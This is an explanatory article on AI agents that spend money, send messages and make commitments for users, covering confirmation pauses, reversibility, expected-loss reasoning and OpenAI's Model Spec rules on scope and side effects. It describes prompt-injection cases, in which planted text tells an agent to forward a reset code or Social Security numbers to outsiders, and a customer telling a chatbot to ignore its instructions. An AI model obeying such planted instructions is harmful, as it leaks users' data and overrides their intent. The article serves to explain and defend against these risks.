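# AI agents that spend money, make commitments and send messages for a user

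## What does an AI agent do on a user's behalf?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes answers. Given one request in ordinary language, an agent can search the web, fill in a form, edit a spreadsheet, pay for a hotel room or send an email. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. In a consumer product, the principal is usually the user. At work, the employer may also be a principal, and its rules may override the employee's instructions.

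Much of an agent's work affects only the user, but a purchase takes money out of an account, and an email reaches someone who never chose to deal with software. Consumer agents that can make purchases and send messages are recent. In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Operator, one of its first agents, which could view web pages in its own browser and type, click and scroll. *Introducing Operator* lists filling out forms and ordering groceries as typical jobs, and its short description of an agent still applies: "you give it a task and it will execute it."

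### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can describe how to book a hotel but cannot book one. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to an ordinary program that sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The list describes what each tool does (open a web page, read the calendar, send an email) and what details it needs.

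The model can write a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a short, structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the address, subject and body of an email to send. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the text the model has received so far. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes either another call or a reply. These steps repeat until the model writes its final reply, reaches a limit, or stops with a question for the user.

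An agent can use the same loop on websites designed for people. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent uses screenshots of its browser window to decide what to click and to adjust when it meets an error. Tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. The agent also had faster ways to work than through the visual browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) listed a text-only browser, a terminal for typed commands, and direct connections to other programs. The agent could, for example, fetch calendar entries through a connection and use the visual browser only for sites designed for people.

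The program, not the model, contacts the hotel's website, so a developer can block a tool call before it runs, pass it to a second model for review, or hold it until the user agrees. A weakness of the loop is that whatever the agent reads, including a stranger's web page, ends up in the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user writes: "Book a hotel for Tuesday and tell my colleague." The request leaves out the city, the price, the colleague's name and what exactly to tell her. An agent with access to the user's calendar, email and a browser might fill the gaps like this:

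| Step | Kind of act |
|---|---|
| Read the calendar and find a meeting in Leeds on Tuesday at nine | Reading |
| Search recent email to see which colleague is coming | Reading |
| Compare rooms near the meeting on a booking site | Reading |
| Save a shortlist in the user's notes | Changing the user's own data |
| Open an account with the booking site | Acting on someone else |
| Accept the site's terms and the hotel's cancellation policy | Acting on someone else |
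| Pay for the room | Acting on someone else |
| Enter the stay in the user's calendar | Changing the user's own data |
| Email the colleague the hotel's name and address | Acting on someone else |

The hotel, the booking site and the colleague are third parties, meaning people or organisations affected by the agent's action, other than its principal. The table also lists the agent's side effects, which are all the changes it causes while doing its task, intended or not. The charge on the card is a side effect that the user asked for. If the new account also signs the user up for a weekly newsletter, that is a side effect that probably nobody asked for.

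These kinds of action can overlap. A calendar entry is the user's own data until the agent adds the colleague as a guest, which sends her an invitation. Reserving a room without paying costs the user nothing, but it may make the room unavailable to other travellers. Products also group actions differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* separates reading from making changes. Under one setting ChatGPT asks before doing either, and under a looser one it can read without asking. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the guide to a personal agent named Grok Bot, has a single list of acts that call for explicit boundaries, which includes sending messages, publishing, making purchases, accepting legal terms, and deleting or overwriting data.

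A consequential action is a purchase, commitment, sign-up, message or similar act that the user cannot easily undo or that reaches a third party. All four actions marked "acting on someone else" in the table are consequential. For such actions, developers commonly build in a confirmation, a pause in which the agent shows the user the specific action and waits for approval. In the hotel case, the natural points for confirmation are just before the agent clicks "Book", with the room, dates and total in view, and again before it sends the email.

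Confirming an action is different from giving an agent permission to visit a website or answering a clarifying question such as "Which colleague?" OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* separates site permission from confirmation, so a user who has allowed ChatGPT onto a booking site still has to approve the booking. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, records that the 2025 agent needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart but could in some cases carry on without an answer when it had only asked for feedback. xAI also tells its users that approving the next action does not reverse finished work. If an agent books a hotel and then drafts an email about it, a user who spots the wrong hotel in the draft has already paid for the room.

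AI companies publish two kinds of document about how their agents behave. A developer specification states how a company's models should behave, so it is evidence of what the company intends. OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* (2025) its primary means of giving people transparency about the rules behind its models' behaviour. A system card reports what the developer measured when it tested a model or product for release, and describes the safeguards. According to the AI Agent Index's summary, the card for the 2025 ChatGPT agent covered prompt injection (the planting of hostile instructions, explained below), invented facts, bias, forbidden uses, and biological and cyber risks, among other things. Both kinds of document come from the company that sells the product. The only outside tester the index names, SecureBio, worked on biological risks, which have little bearing on everyday tasks such as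 booking a hotel.

### Misunderstood, badly executed or misled

An agent can do something its user did not want because it misunderstood the request. For example, a user who asks for a hotel for a meeting in Leeds at nine on Tuesday morning may well need a room on Monday night. An agent that books Tuesday night has followed the request literally, and may have carried out every step correctly. The vaguer the request, the more the agent has to guess, and OpenAI warns users against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." xAI recommends writing limits into the request. In its example, the user asks for a draft budget change, forbids the Bot to alter the campaign or message the agency, and tells it to seek approval after showing the current and proposed values.

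An agent can also make mistakes in carrying out a task it has understood. It may know the right night but select the wrong one in a hotel site's date menu, or mistake a slow page for a failed one, press the button again and pay for two rooms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated such model mistakes as a separate risk from attacks by outsiders, though it relied on user confirmation to guard against both.

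In the remaining case, somebody misled the agent. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. In an example from OpenAI, an agent looking for a restaurant finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile website. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that any AI agent acting in a browser can be a target. Ordinary fraud, such as a listing for a hotel that does not exist, can also mislead an agent without any hidden instructions.

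These failures need separate names because a fix for one may not help with another. A more capable model will probably click the wrong date less often, but it cannot account for a night the user never mentioned. Careful wording by the user makes misunderstanding less likely but gives little protection from a hostile web page. Anthropic checks every action in Claude's browser against what the user asked for. These checks have a fair chance of catching a password code being sent to a stranger, but a vague request gives them much less to compare against.

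Some real incidents fit more than one category. Suppose the booking site ticks the breakfast box in advance and the agent leaves it ticked. One could say that the site misled the agent, that the agent carried out the booking badly, or that the user never said anything about breakfast. A record of the agent's clicks would fit all three accounts.

### The user's agent and the company's chatbot

The hotel may have an agent as well as the traveller, such as a chatbot on its website that answers questions about parking and late arrival and perhaps changes bookings. Both agents can use the same technology and come from the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) sells Presence, which companies use to deploy agents that answer questions, resolve issues, use company systems and take approved actions. Smaller firms have a simpler option. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, includes instructions for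 businesses on setting up an agent to answer customers' questions.

A hotel's chatbot has a different principal from a traveller's own agent. It acts for the hotel, and the traveller is a third party even though she gives it tasks. If the chatbot wrongly promises her a refund, the hotel's commitment is at issue, but if her own agent wrongly accepts a non-refundable rate, hers is at issue. A consumer's agent can usually ask its principal for approval, because the principal set the task and can be reached by phone. A company's chatbot talks to customers all day without a manager following the conversations, so the company has to decide in advance what the chatbot may grant and which cases go to staff.

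The traveller's agent can also ask the hotel's chatbot for a late checkout. Each program is then dealing with a third party, and possibly neither the traveller nor anyone at the hotel is watching.

### What consumer agents could do in late 2026

By November 2026, several products were advertised as able to handle the hotel request. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for completing whole tasks, has a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. OpenAI offers it on paid plans other than the low-priced Go plan. Its suggested uses include looking up information (checking restaurant availability, comparing a utility company's plans), changing the user's own records (reconciling invoices in accounting software) and dealing with others (requesting quotes from businesses, preparing an appointment at the motor vehicle office for the user's approval).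 ChatGPT Work can also run on a schedule or when an event occurs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, so a task may begin with no user at the keyboard.

On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, which are always-on personal agents. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. A dot with no assigned task does background research on its own initiative, but OpenAI restricts it to reading while it does so. It cannot send messages, change what is in an app or control the browser. Since 13 November dots have also been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet. The user must approve each purchase, and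 only some subscribers in the United States can use the wallet, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

Rival products do many of the same things. Grok Bot can send email from its own address, and xAI lets it enter a saved card number at checkout without separate approval for each payment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, Meta's agent, Muse, has more than 10 million users, and shopping is one of its main attractions.

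Everyday use of agents falls short of what they are advertised to do, though. The same article notes that DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents. Sellers can also refuse to deal with them. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists Delta and United Airlines among the companies that ban purchases by agents. If a user wanted a flight to go with the hotel, the agent might be able to compare fares, but she would have to buy the ticket herself.

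## Why treat a purchase or a sent email differently from a file edit?

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the agent had instead created a folder called "Japan trip", it would have misunderstood the request just as badly, but the user could have deleted the folder.

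The developer could have prevented the purchase by building a more reliable model, the company running the agent by requiring approval, the user by doing the shopping herself, and the airline by requiring a human buyer's consent. Shavit and colleagues recommended approval for decisions too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as a large, irreversible payment. For lesser actions, they suggested a log that the user can read afterwards, and said that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. They left open whether some acts, such as forming a contract, should always need approval.

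### Tests for a consequential action

The most obvious test is whether the user can undo the action. In *From Interaction to Impact*, a study by Apple and the University of Washington, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three grades for actions in phone apps: reversible immediately, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. After workshops with twelve experts, they found these grades too simple. Some apps let people retract a message for only two minutes. A shopper can easily cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Even when an action is undone, some effects can remain, such as a notification on someone else's phone.

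It also matters who can undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from a small lab in Singapore, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's principal can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An edit to a private file with a version history usually meets all three, but a deleted account that only customer service can restore fails the second. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how difficult or expensive it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it.

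In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) borrow a distinction from database theory and call an action compensable if it cannot be exactly undone but a further step can lead to an acceptable result. One of their examples is cancelling a ticket for a fee. They class a settled payment as irreversible, along with deleting unique data that has no backup. A better model cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, so they suggest leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. In the hotel example, the agent would compare rooms, check the calendar and settle the dates before paying for anything.

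Another test is whether the action reaches a third party. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues put effects on other users in a separate category, partly because a person who receives sensitive information cannot "unsee" it. A related test is whether the action creates an obligation, such as to pay, to turn up or to follow a website's terms. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the work of financial agents into twelve classes. It rates a draft filing as fully reversible and a filing submitted to a regulator as irreversible with legal effect, even though the two documents may have identical wording.

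Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if someone later deletes the message. Each view fits some emails. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo telling a colleague someone else's salary.

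Information can also leak through a step that looks like reading, because a request to a web page may carry data out with it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and counted the actions that different approval rules would have paused. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for every change would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks would have paused all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the simpler rule produced 1,895 pauses, and the broader rule would have added only nine. The result depends entirely on counting web requests as possible leaks, and 29 hand-picked cases is a small sample.

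The last test is the size of the possible loss. A one-dollar song and a 400-dollar flight may both be non-refundable, and an action that someone can eventually correct may do serious harm in the meantime.

### The tests on everyday tasks

The terms of a particular hotel, airline or app would settle some of the entries below, so the table gives the usual position.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Does it reach a third party? | Does it create an obligation? | Does it release information? | Possible loss to the user |
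|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | Yes, in seconds | No, unless others share the folder | No | No | A moment's confusion |
| Delete a file with no backup | No | No, unless others use it | No | No | Anything from nothing to years of work |
| Draft an email | Yes | No | No | No | A few minutes |
| Send an email | No, though a correction may help | Yes | Sometimes, for example if it accepts an offer | Yes | From a typo to a leaked secret |
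| Send a calendar invitation to guests | Partly: the event goes, but the guests have heard of it | Yes | Seldom a legal one | Yes: time, title, often the guest list | Usually small |
| Book a refundable hotel | Yes, until the deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes: name and payment details | Little before the deadline, up to the full price after it |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: name and payment details | The fare |
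| Start a free trial that renews | Yes, until it renews | Yes | Yes, to pay unless the user cancels | Yes: contact and payment details | Grows with each renewal |
| Post a public comment | Partly: readers may have copied it | Yes, potentially anyone | Seldom | Yes | Hard to put a limit on |
| Open an account | Partly: the company may keep the data | Yes | Yes, the terms of use | Yes: contact details | Usually small, depending on the terms |

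The draft and the sent email may contain the same words, but every answer in the table changes when the agent presses "Send". The free trial is the easiest row to misjudge. It costs nothing on the day it starts, so an agent that looked only at the price would treat it like renaming a file.

People applying such tests to real actions often disagree. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators label actions in phone apps, and the pairs agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95% of the time on whether they would let an agent carry out the action alone, want to confirm it, or insist on doing it themselves, though this figure is somewhat inflated because most of the actions were harmless browsing. Waghmare and Sufi had similar trouble with their own labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, he kept only 75 and moved 67 to a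 more severe class.

### How OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator

OpenAI used two of these considerations for its first browser agent. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that sorted tasks (the user's goals) and actions (the steps towards them) by their potential to harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. In its example, the agent searches for shoes, goes to the shop's checkout page and completes the purchase. Buying the wrong pair would inconvenience and frustrate the user, so the policy required a safeguard at the final step but not during the search.

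Operator could browse without asking. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before actions such as making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. It was also supposed to refuse some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, because OpenAI judged them too risky even with a user watching. Deleting a private appointment affects neither money nor strangers, so OpenAI must have had other concerns too.

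A cruder method sorts actions only by whether they change stored data. *WebOperator* (2025), a research system for browsing agents, treats scrolling, opening menus and ticking boxes as safe, and submitting a form or changing anything on a server as destructive. A program can apply this rule quickly, but the rule groups saving a preferred delivery time with buying the shoes. OpenAI's question about the amount of harm separates the two, although the card gives no formula for weighing harm against ease of reversal.

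### When is it worth interrupting the user?

Let p be the chance that the user does not want an action the agent is about to take, and L the loss if the agent takes that unwanted action. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L.

If it does ask, the user spots some of the errors and stops them. Call that share d. The errors that slip through still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average, and the interruption itself has a cost, c, whether or not anything was wrong. Asking is better when

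p × (1 − d) × L + c < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The agent is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), the user would spot four errors in five (d = 0.8), and an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of attention. For a 400-dollar flight, p × d × L is 16 dollars, or 32 times the value of that attention. For renaming a file, with a loss of perhaps 10 cents, it is 0.004 dollars, less than a hundredth of that value. With these numbers, the agent should start asking at a possible loss of 12.50 dollars. Most of an agent's work would then need no question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions were irreversible, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

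Asking before booking the flight is still worthwhile when the estimates change considerably. The agent could reasonably stop asking only if it booked the wrong flight less than once in 640 attempts. Even if the user were tired of prompts and spotted only one error in ten, asking would save 2 dollars on average for 50 cents of attention. But if d falls to zero, because the user approves everything or the prompt leaves out the date, asking is worth nothing, however large the loss.

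The idea is much older than language-model agents. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

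To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz gave a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not, and the user wants the service or does not. If P is the probability that she wants it, the expected utility of acting is

P × (utility of acting when she wants it) + (1 − P) × (utility of acting when she does not).

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. The two formulas give straight lines when plotted against P, and the lines cross at a threshold above which the program should act. Asking the user adds a third line. A needless question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but asking is slightly worse than doing what the user wanted. This creates two thresholds, so the program does nothing when P is low, asks when P is in the middle and acts when P is high.

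The rule p × d × L > c is Horvitz's upper threshold expressed in dollars. The agent should act without asking only if its confidence that the user wants the action exceeds 1 − c/(d × L). For the flight, that threshold is 99.84%. For the file rename, d × L is 8 cents and asking costs 50 cents, so asking is never worthwhile, even if the agent is almost certainly wrong.

LookOut's errors did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar window. Horvitz still recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program was unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. An agent follows the same advice when it leaves an email in the drafts folder, or fills a shopping basket without placing the order.

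*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the idea to current language models. The agent generates possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. These are clarifying questions ("Which airline do you prefer?"), so the method has no equivalent of d, the user's skill at spotting errors. In one test, the agent guessed animals for 1 point and diagnosed diseases for 10. It scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned version of a rival that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes.

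In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions each to compare rules for choosing which actions get the strongest checks, with the same computing budget for checks under every rule. When the rule ignored consequences and chose the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. When it chose the actions with the highest product of failure probability and consequence, the share fell to 5.82%. Part of that gain came from asking people more often, as the share of actions sent for human approval rose from 6.9% to 12.6%. The simulation also assumes that approval removes 96% of errors, but real users may be far less attentive.

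The cost c varies as well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a surcharge for low-value questions, since the answer may already be in the conversation or available through the agent's tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption. Fifty cents is probably too low for someone in a meeting. If the user is asleep, the agent may have to wait until morning while the fare goes up.

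### Worse deletions and refundable purchases

One objection to singling out purchases and messages is that an agent can do more damage to the user's own files. Deleting the only copy of a thesis is worse than buying the wrong five-dollar phone case. If the user values the thesis at 5,000 dollars, p × d × L is 200 dollars for the thesis and 20 cents for the phone case, so only the deletion justifies a 50-cent interruption.

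Some of Operator's early mistakes support the objection. Before adding its safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday jobs and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Two of these were an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. The remaining three affected only the user's own records: the agent twice removed labels from emails in bulk, and it put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication. The reminder was arguably the most dangerous of the five, and a rule that covered only spending and messages would have missed it. Thirteen errors are too few to estimate how common each kind is.

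Even an ordinary file edit can be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept that work, but it left the conflict unresolved when both edits fell on the same line. Closing a browser tab can also lose text. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. Even for these seemingly harmless actions, an agent has to know whether someone else is working in the document and what the browser has saved.

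A product may still have reason to ask about a five-dollar purchase, because the calculation covers only one action at a time. An agent that buys the same five-dollar phone case a hundred times because the page keeps timing out has spent 500 dollars, though each purchase looked too small to ask about. The displayed price can also be a poor guide to L, as with the free trial. A fixed rule such as "always ask before paying" will interrupt too often, but a user can remember it and notice when the agent breaks it.

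The opposite objection is that shops refund many purchases, so buying something may be no more final than editing a file. This is partly right. But to undo an edit, the user normally needs only her own computer. A refund depends on a seller, a deadline and somebody noticing the mistake in time. Suppose an agent books a 300-dollar hotel room with free cancellation until the day before. If the user notices the error, cancelling costs her perhaps 2 dollars' worth of time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she misses the deadline, the average loss is

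0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 300 = 31.80 dollars.

Multiplying that by p × d gives 1.27 dollars, so the agent should still ask. If the user were certain to notice in time, the figure would be 8 cents and a question would waste her attention. A prompt, clear notice after the booking could therefore give her much of the protection of a question beforehand, provided she reads it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy, in which an agent may act and then notify the user if the original state can be restored exactly, but must ask first or stay within a budget that the user approved in advance if repair has a cost.

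Because of both objections, a single scale with file edits at the safe end and purchases at the dangerous end doesn't work. Whether someone can undo an action is separate from whether it involves a third party. Losing the thesis is irreversible but may affect only its author, while the refundable hotel booking is reversible but involves a third party from the start. Renaming a file is safe on both counts, and buying a non-refundable flight is safe on neither. An agent that checked only one of them would misjudge either the thesis or the hotel.

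### Losses that fall on other people

So far the calculation has included only the user's losses. Suppose an agent is about to send a party invitation to all 500 people in the user's address book, when she meant to invite only her close friends. She might value her own embarrassment at 5 dollars, which makes p × d × L 20 cents, too little to justify asking her. But if each recipient also loses 10 cents' worth of time, the total loss is 55 dollars and p × d × L is 2.20 dollars. The agent should then ask, but it will do so only if somebody has told it to count the recipients' losses.

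Adding other people's losses to L does not solve the whole problem, because p is the chance that the user does not want the action. If she wants to send 500 strangers an advertisement, p is zero, and an agent using this calculation would not ask her first, however much the strangers lose. Asking would not protect them either, since she would say yes. OpenAI's policy for Operator counted harm to others as well as to the user, and its usage rules prohibited spam, fraud and impersonation without consent instead of relying on confirmation.

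## What do developers' written rules require?

Developers instruct agents in their specifications to count other people's losses as well as the user's. OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 has detailed rules on purchases and messages, some of which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026. Most of the document is direct instructions to the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow these instructions but says in both versions that the models people use do not yet fully do so.

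### A limit agreed in advance

In the 2025 version, OpenAI accepts that an agent booking a trip cannot stop for approval at every step. It requires the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets what the agent may do, spend and access without asking again, and when it must come back to the user.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user planning a business trip to London asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport for 15 to 18 March. She tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model replies with a list of terms: non-stop flights, three nights, airport transfers, a total budget of 4,000 dollars and 24 hours to finish. The user had not mentioned a budget or a deadline, so the model proposes both and asks for corrections. Once she agrees, it can book any itinerary that fits those terms without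 confirming each purchase separately.

OpenAI suggests keeping the scope in a partly structured record with the fields allowed_tools, latest_time, max_cost, tool_constraints and additional_details. A program outside the model could compare each tool call with this record. If the agent had already spent 2,600 dollars on flights, the program could block a 1,500-dollar hotel that would take the total over max_cost, even if the model had failed to track the budget. It would not block an acceptably priced flight in the wrong week. A condition such as "near Canary Wharf" would probably go into additional_details, which is free text and much harder for an ordinary program to check. OpenAI offers the record only as an example and does not specify whether max_cost includes a refundable deposit or a tourist tax payable at the hotel.

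The agent must not go beyond its scope, even when that seems to serve the user. Instead, it must explain the problem and ask for a wider scope. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. An agent that passes work to other agents must hold them to the same limits and pass on any order to stop. Some activities, including deception and acquiring resources, are forbidden unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them.

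OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow. An agent that asks about every trivial action may train its user to approve everything. Needless questions reduce d in the earlier formula, the share of errors that the user catches, which makes the important questions less useful too. OpenAI therefore asks the agent to settle the most consequential uncertainties at the start, as in the London example.

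### What counts as a side effect

OpenAI's rule is that an agent should minimize side effects within its scope, especially irreversible ones, and keep them in proportion to the task. Its 2025 list of side effects includes direct expenditures (such as buying a ticket), sending emails, deleting files, changing external documents, sending sensitive data in a web request, expanding access to systems or data, and delegating to another agent. The list also includes generating any text, since that can use up the user's time and money. It therefore cannot be a list of actions that need approval, because the agent would have to ask before writing anything.

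OpenAI's list does not mention opening an account or accepting legal terms, though xAI's guide for users does mention accepting legal terms. OpenAI presents its entries as examples, so an agent that follows the purpose of the rule would still treat a contract with care, even though the word "contract" is not on the list.

OpenAI says the rules are meant partly to prevent "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user may not have intended to allow. Price alone doesn't determine whether a purchase is a bad surprise, since a nine-dollar subscription that the agent accepted along the way may well be one, while a 900-dollar ticket that the user requested is not.

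The agent should also prefer actions it can reverse by itself to actions that leave the user with work to do. In another example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show her the newsletters first and archive the emails instead of deleting them. The agent could move archived emails back to the inbox, but it might not be able to restore a subscription, because that depends on the sender.

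For steps that are hard to reverse, OpenAI recommends making a backup, trying a dry run, and recording what the agent did and how to repair it. A backup can restore a deleted file but cannot reverse a payment. A dry run of a purchase could still go as far as the checkout page, where the agent can check the dates and the total.

OpenAI applies the same caution to some actions that look like reading. In one example, a user asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit and gives the model her income and Social Security number. The model finds a page recommending a "verification" link with both numbers in the web address. Opening the link could reveal them to a stranger, so the model should keep looking for an official source. Waghmare and Sufi's broader approval rule, which treated web requests as possible leaks, would also have required approval here.

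### Messages that nobody requested

If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach that person. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, it must "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own to resolve the problem. OpenAI reasons that the model would be pursuing a goal that the user had not stated and that did not follow from her instructions. The ban therefore covers even a tactful message the peer would welcome.

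Another rule forbids the model from enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. An agent that finds a suspicious payment in its user's accounts should not write to the police on its own initiative.

OpenAI tells the model to be especially careful with a request, such as one to send something, if it does not fit what the user otherwise seems to want, if the user may have left out a word such as "not", or if the origin of the text is unclear. In these cases, the model should lean towards asking the user before any potentially costly action.

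In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a draft email summarising it for her team. The pasted text ends with a request to search her email for "SSN" and forward any matches to an outside address. Because she pasted the text without quotation marks, the request looks like part of her own message, which the model would normally obey. In the correct reply, the model drafts the summary, points out the odd request and asks whether she meant it. A rule about who may give orders could not have prevented the problem, because the request appeared to come from the user.

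### What "root" authority means

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can set them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody during a conversation |
| System | The Model Spec, its policies and messages from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Firms building on OpenAI's models, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; firms can explicitly override the defaults |
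| User | The person using the product, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can explicitly override the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, developers and users, even by implication |

In the 2025 version, the rules on scope, side effects and unrequested messages were all at root level, so even OpenAI could not switch them off with a message during a conversation. The user still had some control over her agent, because the root rule was to stay within the agreed scope, and she helped to set that scope. She could tell the agent to spend 6,000 dollars instead of 4,000 and to stop asking about hotels, and the same rule would then allow more. Once she told the agent to message her peer, that message was no longer unrequested. She could not, however, give the agent permanent authority to do anything, because every scope needed a time limit.

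Only someone with enough authority can widen an agent's scope. In OpenAI's example, a developer has authorised a car dealer's chatbot to offer deals from a catalogue, and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell her a car for one dollar. The chatbot should refuse because developers rank above users. Web pages and the results of tool calls normally have no authority, so text on a shop's website cannot raise an agent's budget.

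### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI moved its side-effect rule from root level down to user level. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the official changelog, which also lists clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. The revision organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed style advice. The side effects listed above are from the 2025 wording.

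In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and regretted the demotion. He also reported an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that the change made no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. This seems right for most tasks, since a user could approve a non-refundable ticket, for example, under either version.

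The two versions could still differ when a user asks the agent to be careless. Suppose she tells it to email every customer at once and not to worry about mistakes. On a literal reading of the 2025 text, the agent had to disregard the second part, because it conflicted with a root-level duty to minimise side effects. The other version puts that duty at user level, where she can override it, but only with an explicit instruction, so being in a hurry would not be enough.

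Developers can also override user-level defaults. A firm that builds a shopping app could instruct the model to complete purchases quickly without looking for a more reversible option. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of what developers have told the model, so the shopper might never see this instruction. Other rules would still limit the firm, including those against deceiving or harming its customers. But the demotion gives the firm a freedom that the shopper did not grant, and in this respect it matters more than Opus's answer suggests.

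According to thezvi, OpenAI kept one part of the old rule at root level, which requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a real shop for a simulation might place orders freely. OpenAI also added a warning against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

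The document still includes the London trip, with the same budget and deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. The rule that the agent may not exceed its limits, even for the user's own good, also remains.

The revised text also gives the example of a user who asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby if it costs less than 20 dollars. An old order confirmation in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy, which she has never told the model about. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then ask her whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than order without mentioning it or add the note without asking. The model should ask, even though she asked for the order and it is within budget, because it has found a fact that could change what she wants. thezvi supports the general point but calls the example odd, since pad thai normally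 contains peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it.

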